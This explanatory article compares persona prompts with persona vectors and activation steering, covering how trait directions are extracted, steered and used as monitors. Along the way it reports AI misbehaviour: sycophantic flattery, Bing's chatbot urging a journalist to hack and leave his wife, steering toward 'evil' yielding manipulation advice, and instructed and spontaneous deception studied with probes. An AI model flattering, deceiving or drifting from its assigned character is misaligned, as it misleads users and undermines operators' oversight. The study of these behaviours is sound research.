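# Persona vectors and activation steering compared with prompts as ways to give a language model a character

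## What does it mean to choose a character for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly adding a plausible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and their replies usually read as the work of one consistent speaker, which is the model's character, or persona. The default character is a polite and helpful AI assistant, but the companies and individuals who build products on a model (its operators) often want a different one, such as a strict tutor or a villain for a game. They have two main ways to get one without retraining the model. They can describe the character in a written prompt, or, if they have access to the model's inner workings, they can use activation steering, which adds a direction associated with a trait to the model's internal numbers while it writes.

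For example, an operator of a service that reviews writers' drafts might want the reviewer to be blunt and honest and never to flatter. The default assistant is a poor fit because chat models are known to agree with and flatter their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. To understand what the operator changes by asking for a different character, we need to know where the default assistant comes from.

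### One model, many speakers

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing, only to predict the next token. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the trained model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token after any sequence of n tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

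Characters enter this procedure indirectly, because people wrote the training text and it is hard to predict a person's next word without some model of the person. The essay *llms roleplay characters* describes an unfinished product review by someone who has used a moisturizer for six weeks and whose skin used to flake around the nose. To continue it well, the model has to guess who the reviewer is and how she talks, and that guess would be useless for continuing a memo about a postponed board meeting. A model at this stage is called a base model. As Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains, it has no default personality and takes on the manner of whatever text it is given.

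Developers introduce the assistant in the second phase, post-training. They give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. A chat template, meaning fixed markers around each message, separates the two speakers. After enough of this training, the model produces the assistant in nearly every conversation. It does so less consistently outside conversations. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting. The model continued the line as if it were a field in a programmer's notebook file and filled in the rest of the file's metadata instead of writing a poem.

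### Selecting a character, or making one up

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, generalize from observations like this. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training (the first phase), and post-training elicits and refines one of them. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Shanahan and colleagues. On this view, a persona prompt is evidence about who is speaking. It changes how probable each speaker is, and the model's continuations change accordingly.

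Shanahan and colleagues add that the model never commits to one character in advance. They compare it to a game of 20 questions in which the answering player has not picked an object. Each answer is consistent with the earlier ones, so the set of possible objects shrinks, but a user who regenerates the reply naming the object will sometimes get a different one. A prompt likewise rules out most characters but leaves a range of others. For example, "blunt, honest reviewer" fits both a kind teacher with high standards and a bully who enjoys passing judgment.

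Some evidence from inside models suggests that they represent character traits before they are trained as assistants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that trait directions from early in pre-training still steered the fully post-trained model. But a model may not express a character it has learned until post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested a model exposed to its intended persona from the first token of pre-training. Before post-training, it scored 52.1% on the ConstitutionEval test, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). Most of the difference between the two appeared only after post-training.

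The main doubt is whether post-training selects a well-defined character. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argued in *the void* that developers began with a highly underspecified assistant and left the model to fill in the rest. A reader discussing *the void* on the forum LessWrong compared this to two people writing a dialogue together, one of whom plays a "xyzzy", a kind of alien. The notes describe its planet and common sayings but not its favorite video games, so when the question comes up, the writer invents an answer and builds on it. Claude seems to do the same. According to *llms roleplay characters*, Anthropic asked for someone kind, curious and ethical, and Claude has at times also claimed to live in San Francisco.

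Another reader, who agreed with most of the essay, thought that post-training is strong enough to override whatever leanings a model picked up earlier. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a result consistent with this view. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. The reply on the forum was that many different characters could give the same good answers during training, so training on the answers does not determine which character the model ends up with. This seems right, but it is hard to test because the characters would behave differently only in situations that the training never covered.

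Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which the *user* was announcing the result of a coin flip. Heads meant a task the assistant prefers, and tails meant one it would strongly prefer to avoid. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while its base model was near even across many variants of the test. So the assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote for the user, which would not be expected if the model simply kept its characters separate.

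Underspecification is a practical concern for the operator. A few sentences about a reviewer give far less detail than anything a developer writes for its assistant, and the model fills in the rest.

### The blunt reviewer by prompt and by direction

The usual place for a persona prompt is the system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before the user's first message. For the reviewer it could read:

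> You review drafts for working writers. You are blunt and honest. Begin with the most serious problem. Praise only what deserves it, and do not soften your verdict because the author is upset or disagrees.

The model processes these sentences like any other text. They stay in its input throughout the conversation, and each new token depends on them and on everything the user has typed since.

Activation steering changes a model's activations instead of the words in its prompt. A model is a stack of layers, or stages of computation, often a few dozen of them. Each layer computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The residual stream is the running list for a token that every layer reads from and adds to. A list of numbers is also a vector, a point in a space with many dimensions, and some directions in that space are associated with traits. Such a direction is called a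 persona vector. Researchers usually find it by averaging the activations over text that shows the trait and subtracting the average over text that does not.

To get the blunt reviewer by steering, the operator would delete the persona prompt and, at every token the model writes, add a multiple of an honesty vector to the residual stream or subtract a multiple of a sycophancy vector. The later layers would then receive activations closer to those that accompany frank text, making "the opening drags" more likely relative to "what a lovely opening".

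*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) describes a small case in which the two routes produce the same behavior, the disclaimer voice ("I'm just an AI"). Maczan asked eight post-trained open models of up to 9 billion parameters questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?", with and without the chat template. A judge model (a second language model that rates responses against written criteria) marked which responses contained a disclaimer and which used an "I feel" voice. Maczan also labeled 87 responses by hand and agreed with the judge on every disclaimer. With the template, the models disclaimed in 53% of responses and used the "I feel" voice in 1%. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%.

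Maczan then computed a disclaimer direction in three of the models and added it at a middle layer, at every token. The percentages are the share of responses with a disclaimer:

| Model | No template | No template, direction added | Template | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 65% |

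When the direction replaced the template, all three models disclaimed at least as often as they had with the template. Maczan infers that the template acts inside the model like adding a fixed vector. The rates are consistent with this but don't establish it, because two interventions can produce equal rates through different mechanisms, and Maczan did not trace the circuit. Maczan also used the same prompts to find the direction and to test it. In Qwen, a random direction of equal length lowered disclaimers by 25 points, which Maczan cannot explain. Still, changing the surrounding text and changing the activations shifted how the models spoke about themselves by similar amounts.

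### Why one trait is less than a person

A good reviewer has to notice plot holes, quote bad sentences, and recognize a draft that works. A vector for one trait supplies none of these abilities. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, give some idea of how much it leaves out. They used system prompts to make three open models play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the main directions along which the roles differ. They needed between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variation.

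The first line runs from fantastical figures (bards, ghosts) to roles that resemble the default assistant. In Qwen and Llama, "reviewer" is among the five roles closest to the assistant end, so an operator who wants a reviewer does not have to move the model far. Making the reviewer blunt is less convenient, because Llama's default assistant is close to the traits "diplomatic" and "supportive". In Qwen the third line seems to run from empathetic to blunt, though Lu and colleagues mark that interpretation with a question mark. The roles at its blunt end are hacker, spy, saboteur, smuggler and robot. Several of these involve deception, and it is an open question whether a push in that direction would produce a franker critic or a less honest one.

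Such bundles would be expected on the simulated-character view, because traits occur together in human writing and evidence for one is therefore evidence for others. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then also gave the number of US states as 38, as a 19th-century speaker would.

Removing a trait also doesn't supply its apparent opposite. Maczan found that the directions for "I'm just an AI" and "I feel" point weakly the same way, with cosine similarities between 0.17 and 0.44 (1 would mean identical directions and −1 opposite ones), so the two are not opposite ends of a single scale. Maczan also found that suppressing the disclaimers left the "I feel" voice mostly unchanged. Similarly, a model that has stopped flattering may give the writer no more useful feedback than before.

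### Choosing, holding, and three tests

A model can take on the right character at first and lose it later in the conversation. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine told the journalist Kevin Roose during a two-hour conversation that it wanted to hack other computers, and encouraged him to leave his wife. This was certainly not the character its developers had chosen. Lu and colleagues distinguish constructing a persona from stabilizing it, and conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona. Shanahan and colleagues had earlier suggested that a character can change because the description in the prompt is brief, while the conversation keeps growing and what the user adds can extend or overwrite that description. When this happens gradually and without anyone asking for it, Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn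 LLM Conversations*, and others call it persona drift. A user can also change the character on purpose.

Any method of giving a model a character therefore has to pass three tests. One is reliability, the degree to which the requested character appears when the operator asks for it. Researchers commonly have a judge model give each response a trait score, which rates how strongly the response shows the trait. Lu and colleagues found that models usually take on roles close to the assistant while still introducing themselves as an AI, so their judge distinguished full role-play from partial role-play. Partial role-play may be enough for an operator who only wants frank reviews.

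The character should also not affect choices unrelated to it. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes two tasks that check this. The model gets a persona with a high or low appetite for risk, then chooses a sales region, which the persona should influence, and a phone case color, which it should not. The two results have to be read together, because a model unaffected by the persona would do perfectly on the phone case task.

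The second test is for side effects on capability, such as whether the model still gets facts right, reasons properly and writes connected prose. Judge models often rate this last quality separately, as coherence. Maczan's study shows that a small increase in steering strength can make responses incoherent. Fewer than 1% of responses were broken text when the disclaimer direction was multiplied by 2, compared with 15% at 3 and 100% at 6.

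The third test is resistance to user override. Suppose the writer calls the review cruel and orders the reviewer to be encouraging from now on. A persona prompt competes with that order inside the same input. An added vector is outside the text, so it gives the writer no sentence to contradict. But the writer's words still affect every other number the model computes, and that influence may be enough to bring the flattery back.

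## How is the direction for a trait found and used to steer?

Researchers find the direction for a trait such as flattery by having the model act out the trait and its opposite many times and comparing its activations in the two cases. This takes more work than writing a persona prompt, which an operator can do in a minute, because nobody can see which direction corresponds to a trait by looking at the model's weights. Chen and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in 2025, and later studies have reused it with small changes.

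### From a description to a vector

The procedure begins with a short description of the trait. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". From this description, a capable language model writes instructions that bring out the trait, instructions that bring out its opposite, questions to ask, and a rubric for the judge model. The choice of model for this step seems to matter little, since in *PERSONA* (2026) the vectors still worked well when small open models had written the instructions.

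Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, followed the procedure for seven traits, including sycophancy, whose opposite they call "candid". They wrote five differently worded instructions for each side. A typical sycophantic instruction is to agree with users and "tell them what they want to hear", even when that makes the answer less accurate. The model then answered 20 questions that could bring out the trait under each instruction. For the draft reviewer, a suitable question would be "I think this chapter is ready to publish. Do you agree?" This gives 100 combinations per side, and the variety keeps the result from depending on any one phrasing.

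Models don't always follow the instruction, so a judge model rates every response from 0 to 100 on both the intended trait and coherence. Wu and Henriksson kept only responses that scored at least 50 on both. Without this filter, refusals and garbled text would shift the averages.

The researchers then run each remaining response through the model again, together with its prompt, and record the activations. They average these over the tokens of the response, which gives one vector per response at each layer. Finally, they average over all the responses on each side and subtract:

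> v = mean(h with trait) − mean(h without trait)

Here h is the average activation of one response at a given layer, and v is the persona vector for that layer. The vector has as many components as the residual stream has dimensions, for example 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B. Both sets of responses answer the same questions in the same language, so the subtraction removes what they share and leaves what differs, which is hopefully the trait.

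Another 20 questions are used only for testing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tested its vectors on neutral questions, with ten answers to each, and compared the trait scores with and without steering. Testing on separate questions guards against accepting a vector that works only on the material it came from. Maczan's study of disclaimers did not take this precaution. Lu and colleagues built their role vectors in much the same way, starting with 1,200 responses per role and then filtering them.

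### Adding the vector

Steering uses the vector in one line of arithmetic:

> h′ = h + αv

In this formula h is the activation of the current token at the chosen layer, h′ is the activation that the later layers receive, and α is the steering strength.

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, and the averages came to (3, 1) for flattering responses and (1, 1) for candid ones. Then v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). The number 1 appears in second place on both sides and cancels. If the activation at some token is (1, 2) and α is 1.5, steering gives

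> h′ = (1, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (4, 2)

The activation now lies further in the flattering direction than the average flattering response. The second number, which might carry information about the draft under review, is unchanged. The operator who wants a blunt reviewer would use a negative strength. With α = −0.5, the same activation becomes (0, 2).

The vector can also pick up features that happen to accompany the trait. If the flattering responses in this example contained more exclamation marks, and the second number tracked those, the averages might be (3, 2) and (1, 1). The vector would then be (2, 1), and steering toward flattery would also produce more exclamation marks.

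### Layer, tokens and strength

The procedure yields a vector for every layer, and the operator has to pick one. Wu and Henriksson took the layer at about half the model's depth. Others try several layers and keep the one with the strongest effect. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) did this for Qwen3 8B in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* and found that the best layers for different traits were close together, most often layer 20. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared layers in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80. Steering toward honesty worked best around layer 26 and steering toward compassion at layer 29. With a fixed vector at high strengths, coherence on the compassion task collapsed beyond layer 30, so choosing a layer slightly too deep can make the output incoherent.

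The push can also be divided among layers. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) varied its strength along a bell curve over the model's depth. This improved honesty over both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models. In two of them, the bell curve also beat uniform and random allocations of the same total strength, so it mattered which layers got more of the push, as well as how strong it was overall.

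The operator must choose which tokens' activations to average when making the vector and which to change when steering. Averaging over the response is standard but may not be best. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) steered Llama 3.1 70B most effectively with vectors from the last token of the prompt, though classifiers trained on the response tokens were better at detecting deception. Some steering programs change the activations at every token, including those of the prompt, and others only at the tokens the model generates.

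Steering strength has the most visible effect. Lambert describes a model steered toward evil. At a strength of 0.5, its advice is slightly less ethical but still mostly helpful. At 1.5, it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5, it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. For nine of the ten personality vectors in *PERSONA*, the measured trait rose almost in a straight line with strength (R² above 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect line). Lambert notes evidence that the effect eventually declines as strength increases further.

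One plausible reason is that most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so adding a long vector makes everything else proportionally smaller. In the two-number example, the second number makes up 0.89 of the length of (1, 2). Steering with α = 1.5 changes the activation to (4, 2) and reduces that share to 0.45. With α = 10, the activation becomes (21, 2) and the share falls to 0.09. If the second number encoded what the draft was about, the later layers would now receive only a weak signal of the topic.

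Strengths from different studies are not directly comparable because the push also depends on the length of v. If v in the example were shortened to length 1, the operator would need α = 3 to produce the same (4, 2). Wu and Henriksson multiplied the raw difference between the averages by 2. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* instead expressed the push as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer, which allows comparisons between models.

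### A vector made with persona prompts

The instructions at the start of this procedure are persona prompts, so the vector is itself derived from prompting. It stores the average effect that one set of prompts had on the model's activations.

The wording of the prompts therefore matters. Wu and Henriksson's sample instruction for their "impolite" vector is to be "direct and blunt without concern for social niceties or courtesy". An operator who used that vector for the reviewer would probably get rudeness along with frankness, because the prompts combined the two. The format of the prompts can also affect the direction. In *Rift* (2026), a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) learned to recognize a small model's lies about geography, and then separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. The same was true for all six pairings of topics. But the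 lies shared a prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template rather than lies in general.

The procedure also fails if the model won't write responses that show the trait. Zeng and colleagues could not make an evil vector for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in the usual way, because the model refused to write any examples once "evil" appeared in the system prompt. However, a vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model (one with some additional training) did steer the original toward evil.

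In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared how a prompt and a vector change a model's activations. They took responses that a model had written under a persona prompt and ran each one through the model twice, with the prompt and without it. The difference between the two activations at a given layer and token is the prompt's push on that token. A fixed vector pushes equally on every token, so it would reproduce the prompt's effect at that layer exactly if the prompt's pushes all had the same direction and length. But their lengths varied a great deal. When they prompted Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the prompt pushed hard on some tokens and barely affected others.

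Some newer methods therefore vary the steering strength. Heyman and Vandeputte train a small function that estimates the right strength for each token from its activation. Herbster and colleagues draw a boundary between the two sets of responses and correct only tokens on the wrong side of it. In the example above, the boundary might be where the first number equals 2, halfway between the averages. A program steering toward candor would leave (1, 2) unchanged and move (4, 2) either to the candid average, giving (1, 2), or to its mirror image across the boundary, giving (0, 2).

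### Earlier steering methods

Treating a concept as a direction is an older idea than large language models. Lambert traces it to Word2vec, a method that assigns a vector to each word. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". In 2023, Turner and colleagues steered large language models by adding vectors made from contrasting inputs, a method called activation addition. The same year, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which uses contrasting prompts to find directions for concepts such as honesty.

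Rimsky and colleagues followed with contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs of examples. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) applied it to five personality traits, using 200 pairs of sentences for each. The sentences in a pair showed opposite ends of the trait but matched in length, topic and grammar. The method computes the difference between the two sentences' last-token activations in each pair, averages the 200 differences and scales the result to length 1.

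Heyman and Vandeputte point out that all three methods steer with the same formula, h′ = h + αv, and differ in how they obtain v. The persona-vector procedure mainly added a judge to discard bad examples and automation that needs only a description of the trait. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that this kind of steering works well for some behaviors but is unreliable or even counterproductive for others, a weakness the persona-vector procedure inherited.

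### Honesty directions

Honesty has received more attention than most traits, and the draft reviewer needs it. Herbster and colleagues made their honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which the model has failed at something, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts that differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. This is a good design because little besides honesty can differ between the two sides. With the dishonest prompt still in place, steering brought honesty scores to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, while coherence stayed between 87 and 89.

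The same direction also helped in settings unlike those scenarios. It raised scores on MASK, a test of whether models assert what they believe, and reduced deception in the game *Among Us*. It doubled the rate at which researchers found behaviors that other developers had deliberately trained models to hide.

A direction made from instructed lies may not apply to lies that nobody asked for. The same question arises for any persona vector, since an operator wants to stop flattery, for example, that appears without an instruction. Luikham compared directions in Llama 3.1 70B from cases where the system prompt told the model to deceive and cases where the scenario only gave it a reason to. The two directions overlapped but were far from identical. Averaged over response tokens, their cosine similarity was 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

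The instructed direction still steered the uninstructed case well. Adding it raised the fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, and subtracting it turned 97% of the responses that had contained fabrications into honest ones. Random directions of the same strength did so 35% of the time, so a fair part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the model. Strengths above 1 damaged coherence.

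In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, including facts, logic and events in fiction. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. To collect these, they asked Llama 3.3 70B science questions, asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to agree. The probes scored about 0.55 on these lies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

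A probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on each, so the model has some direction common to all of them. But steering with that general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering with directions specific to one kind of truth increased it. Ying and colleagues also found that sycophantic lies are closer to other falsehoods in base models than in chat models. For the 70B model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 after.

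An honesty vector made from true and false statements about geography might therefore make a reviewer more careful about geography but no less flattering about prose. Making the vector from examples of flattery would be safer.

### When the directions form

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* repeated the extraction on 17 versions of OLMo-3 7B that its developers saved and published from throughout its training. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the study replaced the system prompts with descriptions of a character called Alex and turned each question into a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's wallet.

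Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may form even earlier, but the procedure can't find them until the model writes coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector was still barely usable at the end of pre-training. The study attributes this difference to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text, which seems plausible, though four traits are too few to establish it.

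The directions kept changing after they first appeared. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, although they already steered the post-trained model. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results, with several exceptions. For example, it was easier than OLMo-3 to steer toward humor, and vectors for evil taken before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its post-trained version.

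The study also made evil vectors from three kinds of text (descriptions, dialogues and narration) and tested each vector on all three. Eight of the nine combinations gave a statistically significant increase in the evil score, though the average increases were modest, at roughly 10 to 13 points out of 100. This is evidence against the worry about templates, because a vector that had recorded only the format of its prompts should not transfer to other kinds of text.

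### One direction, four tasks

All of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. Two parts of the hypothesis matter for steering: a longer vector should represent more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors should represent both concepts together.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both parts. In one experiment, he trained a single vector that steers for four tasks, including negative sentiment, and produces only one task's behavior at each of four strengths. In the other, he trained two vectors that each steer for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

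If the same direction can mean four things, it is hard to say that a direction *is* a trait. Hewitt found his vectors by adjusting their numbers step by step until they had the effects he wanted, whereas the persona-vector procedure averages activations over examples. A critic could object that a search like Hewitt's, over thousands of dimensions, can find many odd things. Hewitt sees no reason to call averages more natural, since an average in so many dimensions is also a strange object, and he invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that rules out his examples.

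Some evidence for ordinary persona vectors doesn't depend on such a definition. *PERSONA* tested directly whether adding more of a vector gives more of the trait. Over the strengths tested it usually did, with trait scores following nearly straight lines. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. But a trait score would not reveal a second behavior that the judge wasn't asked to look for, and the results don't show what happens at strengths outside the tested range.

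Other results make it doubtful that each trait has exactly one direction. The early and late persona vectors in OLMo-3 differ considerably, yet both steer the model. Luikham's two deception directions were almost perpendicular when he took them from the last prompt token (cosine similarities of 0.05 and 0.01 at layer 35), yet vectors from that token at somewhat earlier layers steered best. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models while they filled in questionnaires about risk or performed risky tasks. The directions that changed what the models reported were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A vector could thus make the reviewer describe itself as frank without making its reviews any franker.

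Steering can still work. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that it requires only places in the model where adding a vector has predictable effects, not perfect linearity. When a concept does not lie along a straight line, the effects of steering in a straight line are harder to predict, which *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) suggests as a possible reason for incoherent output.

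Hewitt's result rules out the common inference that a vector must be the model's representation of flattery if adding it makes the model more flattering. The tests support only the narrower claim that adding a particular vector to a particular model, at a given layer and within a tested range of strengths, raises the trait score. That is enough for an operator who only wants to steer, but using the same vector to detect which traits are active needs separate evidence. An operator who doubles the strength, or adds a second vector for politeness, should run the test questions again, including some unrelated to flattery.

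## Can the direction show which character is active?

An operator with access to the model's activations can also use a persona vector to measure how far the activations at any token point along the trait's direction, without changing what the model writes. A persona prompt is only an input, so an operator who relies on one has to read the reviews, or have a judge model read them, to find out whether the reviewer has started to flatter.

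### From activation to reading

The measurement is called a projection:

> s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation, v is the persona vector and s is the reading. The dot product h · v multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. In the two-number example, the flattery vector was (2, 0), which has length 2. The unsteered activation (1, 2) and the steered one (4, 2) give

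> s = (1 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 2 = 1
>
> s = (4 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 2 = 4

Candid responses have an average reading of 1 and flattering responses an average of 3, so steering moved this token's reading from typical for a candid response to well above typical for a flattering one.

The entire rise comes from the steering itself, which adds α‖v‖, here 1.5 × 2 = 3, to the reading at the steered layer, whatever the model then writes. An operator who steers against flattery therefore can't confirm that it worked by checking the same direction at the same layer, because the reading would fall even if the reviews were as flattering as before.

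Raw readings are hard to compare between studies. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, do not divide by ‖v‖. Omitting that division here would turn readings of 1 and 4 into 2 and 8. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) converts projections into scores from 0 to 100, using a neutral prompt as the reference. A simpler scale for the reviewer would put the candid average at 0 and the flattering average at 100. The steered token would then score 150, outside the range between the two averages.

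A reading also includes anything else the vector picked up. When flattering responses contained more exclamation marks, the example vector became (2, 1), which gives the candid average a reading of about 1.3 and the flattering average about 3.6. A review that is exactly as candid as the candid average but full of exclamation marks might have an activation of (1, 4). Its reading is about 2.7, closer to the flattering average than to the candid one.

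### Reading before the answer begins

A reading would be most useful before the model writes anything, and the last token of the prompt is a plausible place to take it. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activations at that position, and its layers can copy information there from every earlier token, including the persona prompt and the user's question. If the reply is about to open with "What a lovely chapter", those activations must already make that opening likely. But later tokens can draw on the persona prompt directly, so the activations at the last prompt token need not contain a plan for the whole reply, and a review that opens frankly can turn flattering in its third paragraph.

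Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, take the reading even earlier, at the last token of the system prompt, before the user types anything. They built a tool for people who design their own chatbots. It projects that token's activation in Llama 3.2 3B onto vectors for eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, and draws the results as a diagram of the chatbot's predicted character. As the amount of a trait requested in the system prompt increased, the readings changed roughly linearly, though the relationship was weak for hallucination (making things up).

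In an online study of the tool, participants' expectations differed from its readings for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyze. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that people misjudge the chatbots they design. But they compared the expectations with the model's activations rather than its behavior, so the readings could also be wrong. The diagram increased participants' trust without changing how they revised their prompts. That added trust is a little worrying because the readings still need to be checked against behavior.

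Sun and Zhang averaged their readings over the tokens of the response. They made an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B and had the model play six games, such as deciding how much of $100 to give to another player. It played each game with five different instructions to be altruistic, with five to be selfish, and with no instruction. Altruistic instructions gave higher readings than selfish ones in the same game, and the games where those instructions produced the most altruistic answers also had the highest readings.

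However, the readings with no instruction were about the same as those with selfish instructions. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may lie along some other direction, in which case a low altruism reading would not distinguish a selfish player from an indifferent one. Likewise, a low flattery reading would not guarantee a frank review.

Both studies compare one prompt with another, which is easier than the operator's task. The operator already knows the prompt and needs to find which of a thousand reviews, all written under the instruction to be blunt, came out flattering anyway. Suppose every answer under a flattering prompt has a reading near 3 and every answer under a candid prompt has a reading near 1. Readings and trait scores will be strongly correlated over all the answers, even if the readings can't distinguish between answers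 under the same prompt. A good test would therefore calculate the correlation separately for each prompt.

### Detecting concepts in text

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford, tests detection more systematically. It uses 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and passages containing each one, written by a language model. The passages without the concept were mostly ordinary responses to other instructions, but the test set also included harder ones that used a related word in a different sense. For each concept, a method learned from 144 labeled examples and then classified about 72 new ones.

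The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. These are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | How it scores a passage | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Projects activations onto the difference between two averages | 0.942 |
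| Linear probe | Projects them onto a direction trained to separate the examples | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | Projects them onto a direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 |
| Prompted judge | Asks a language model to rate the passage | 0.929 |
| Word counts | Counts words and ignores activations | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses a feature learned without labels | 0.695 |

The differences among the top three methods are not statistically significant, so difference-in-means, the simplest, did as well as methods that need training. Researchers also use it to make persona vectors. One reading in Llama 3.3 70B takes only 8,192 multiplications, while a judge model has to process the whole response.

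These results call for some caution, because word counts came within 0.03 of the best score without using the model's internals. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to identify most of these concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of concepts favors particular words and misses high-level abstractions. Flattery is harder to identify from vocabulary, because "this scene is wonderful" can be flattery or a fair verdict, depending on the review.

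Rare traits are also hard to monitor, even with a good detector. Suppose a reading flags 90% of flattering reviews and 10% of the others, and 1 review in 100 is flattering. Out of 1,000 reviews, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, so it would make sense to have a judge model check the flagged reviews before acting on them.

AxBench also suggests that detecting a concept and controlling it are different problems. When Wu and colleagues chose autoencoder features by how well each detected a concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering with those features got slightly worse. Prompting beat all the steering methods at producing the concepts.

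### The scholar from 1500

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tested whether a direction that tracks a model's answers also produces them. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500 and judge statements that people of that time wrongly believed. The persona raised the share of these falsehoods that the models called true from 3–6% to 41–89%. Truth probes, like those of Ying and colleagues, also shifted toward "true".

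On its own, this result makes the probe look like an ideal monitor, because the persona changes what the model treats as true, the probe detects the change, and the answer follows. But if the answer depended on the truth direction, removing that direction should bring back the modern answers. To remove a direction, a researcher subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it. In the two-number example, removing the flattery direction turns both (1, 2) and (4, 2) into (0, 2), so the later layers can no longer use the first number to distinguish them.

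Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%. For example, if a model called 5% of the falsehoods true without the persona and 65% with it, a 13% reduction of that 60-point effect would still leave it calling about 57% of them true. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect.

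The persona prompt probably changes the reading and the answer separately, so the two rise and fall together although neither controls the other. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less sure about the mechanism. He tested only linear probes, and a model might also represent truth in some nonlinear way that his removal method leaves intact.

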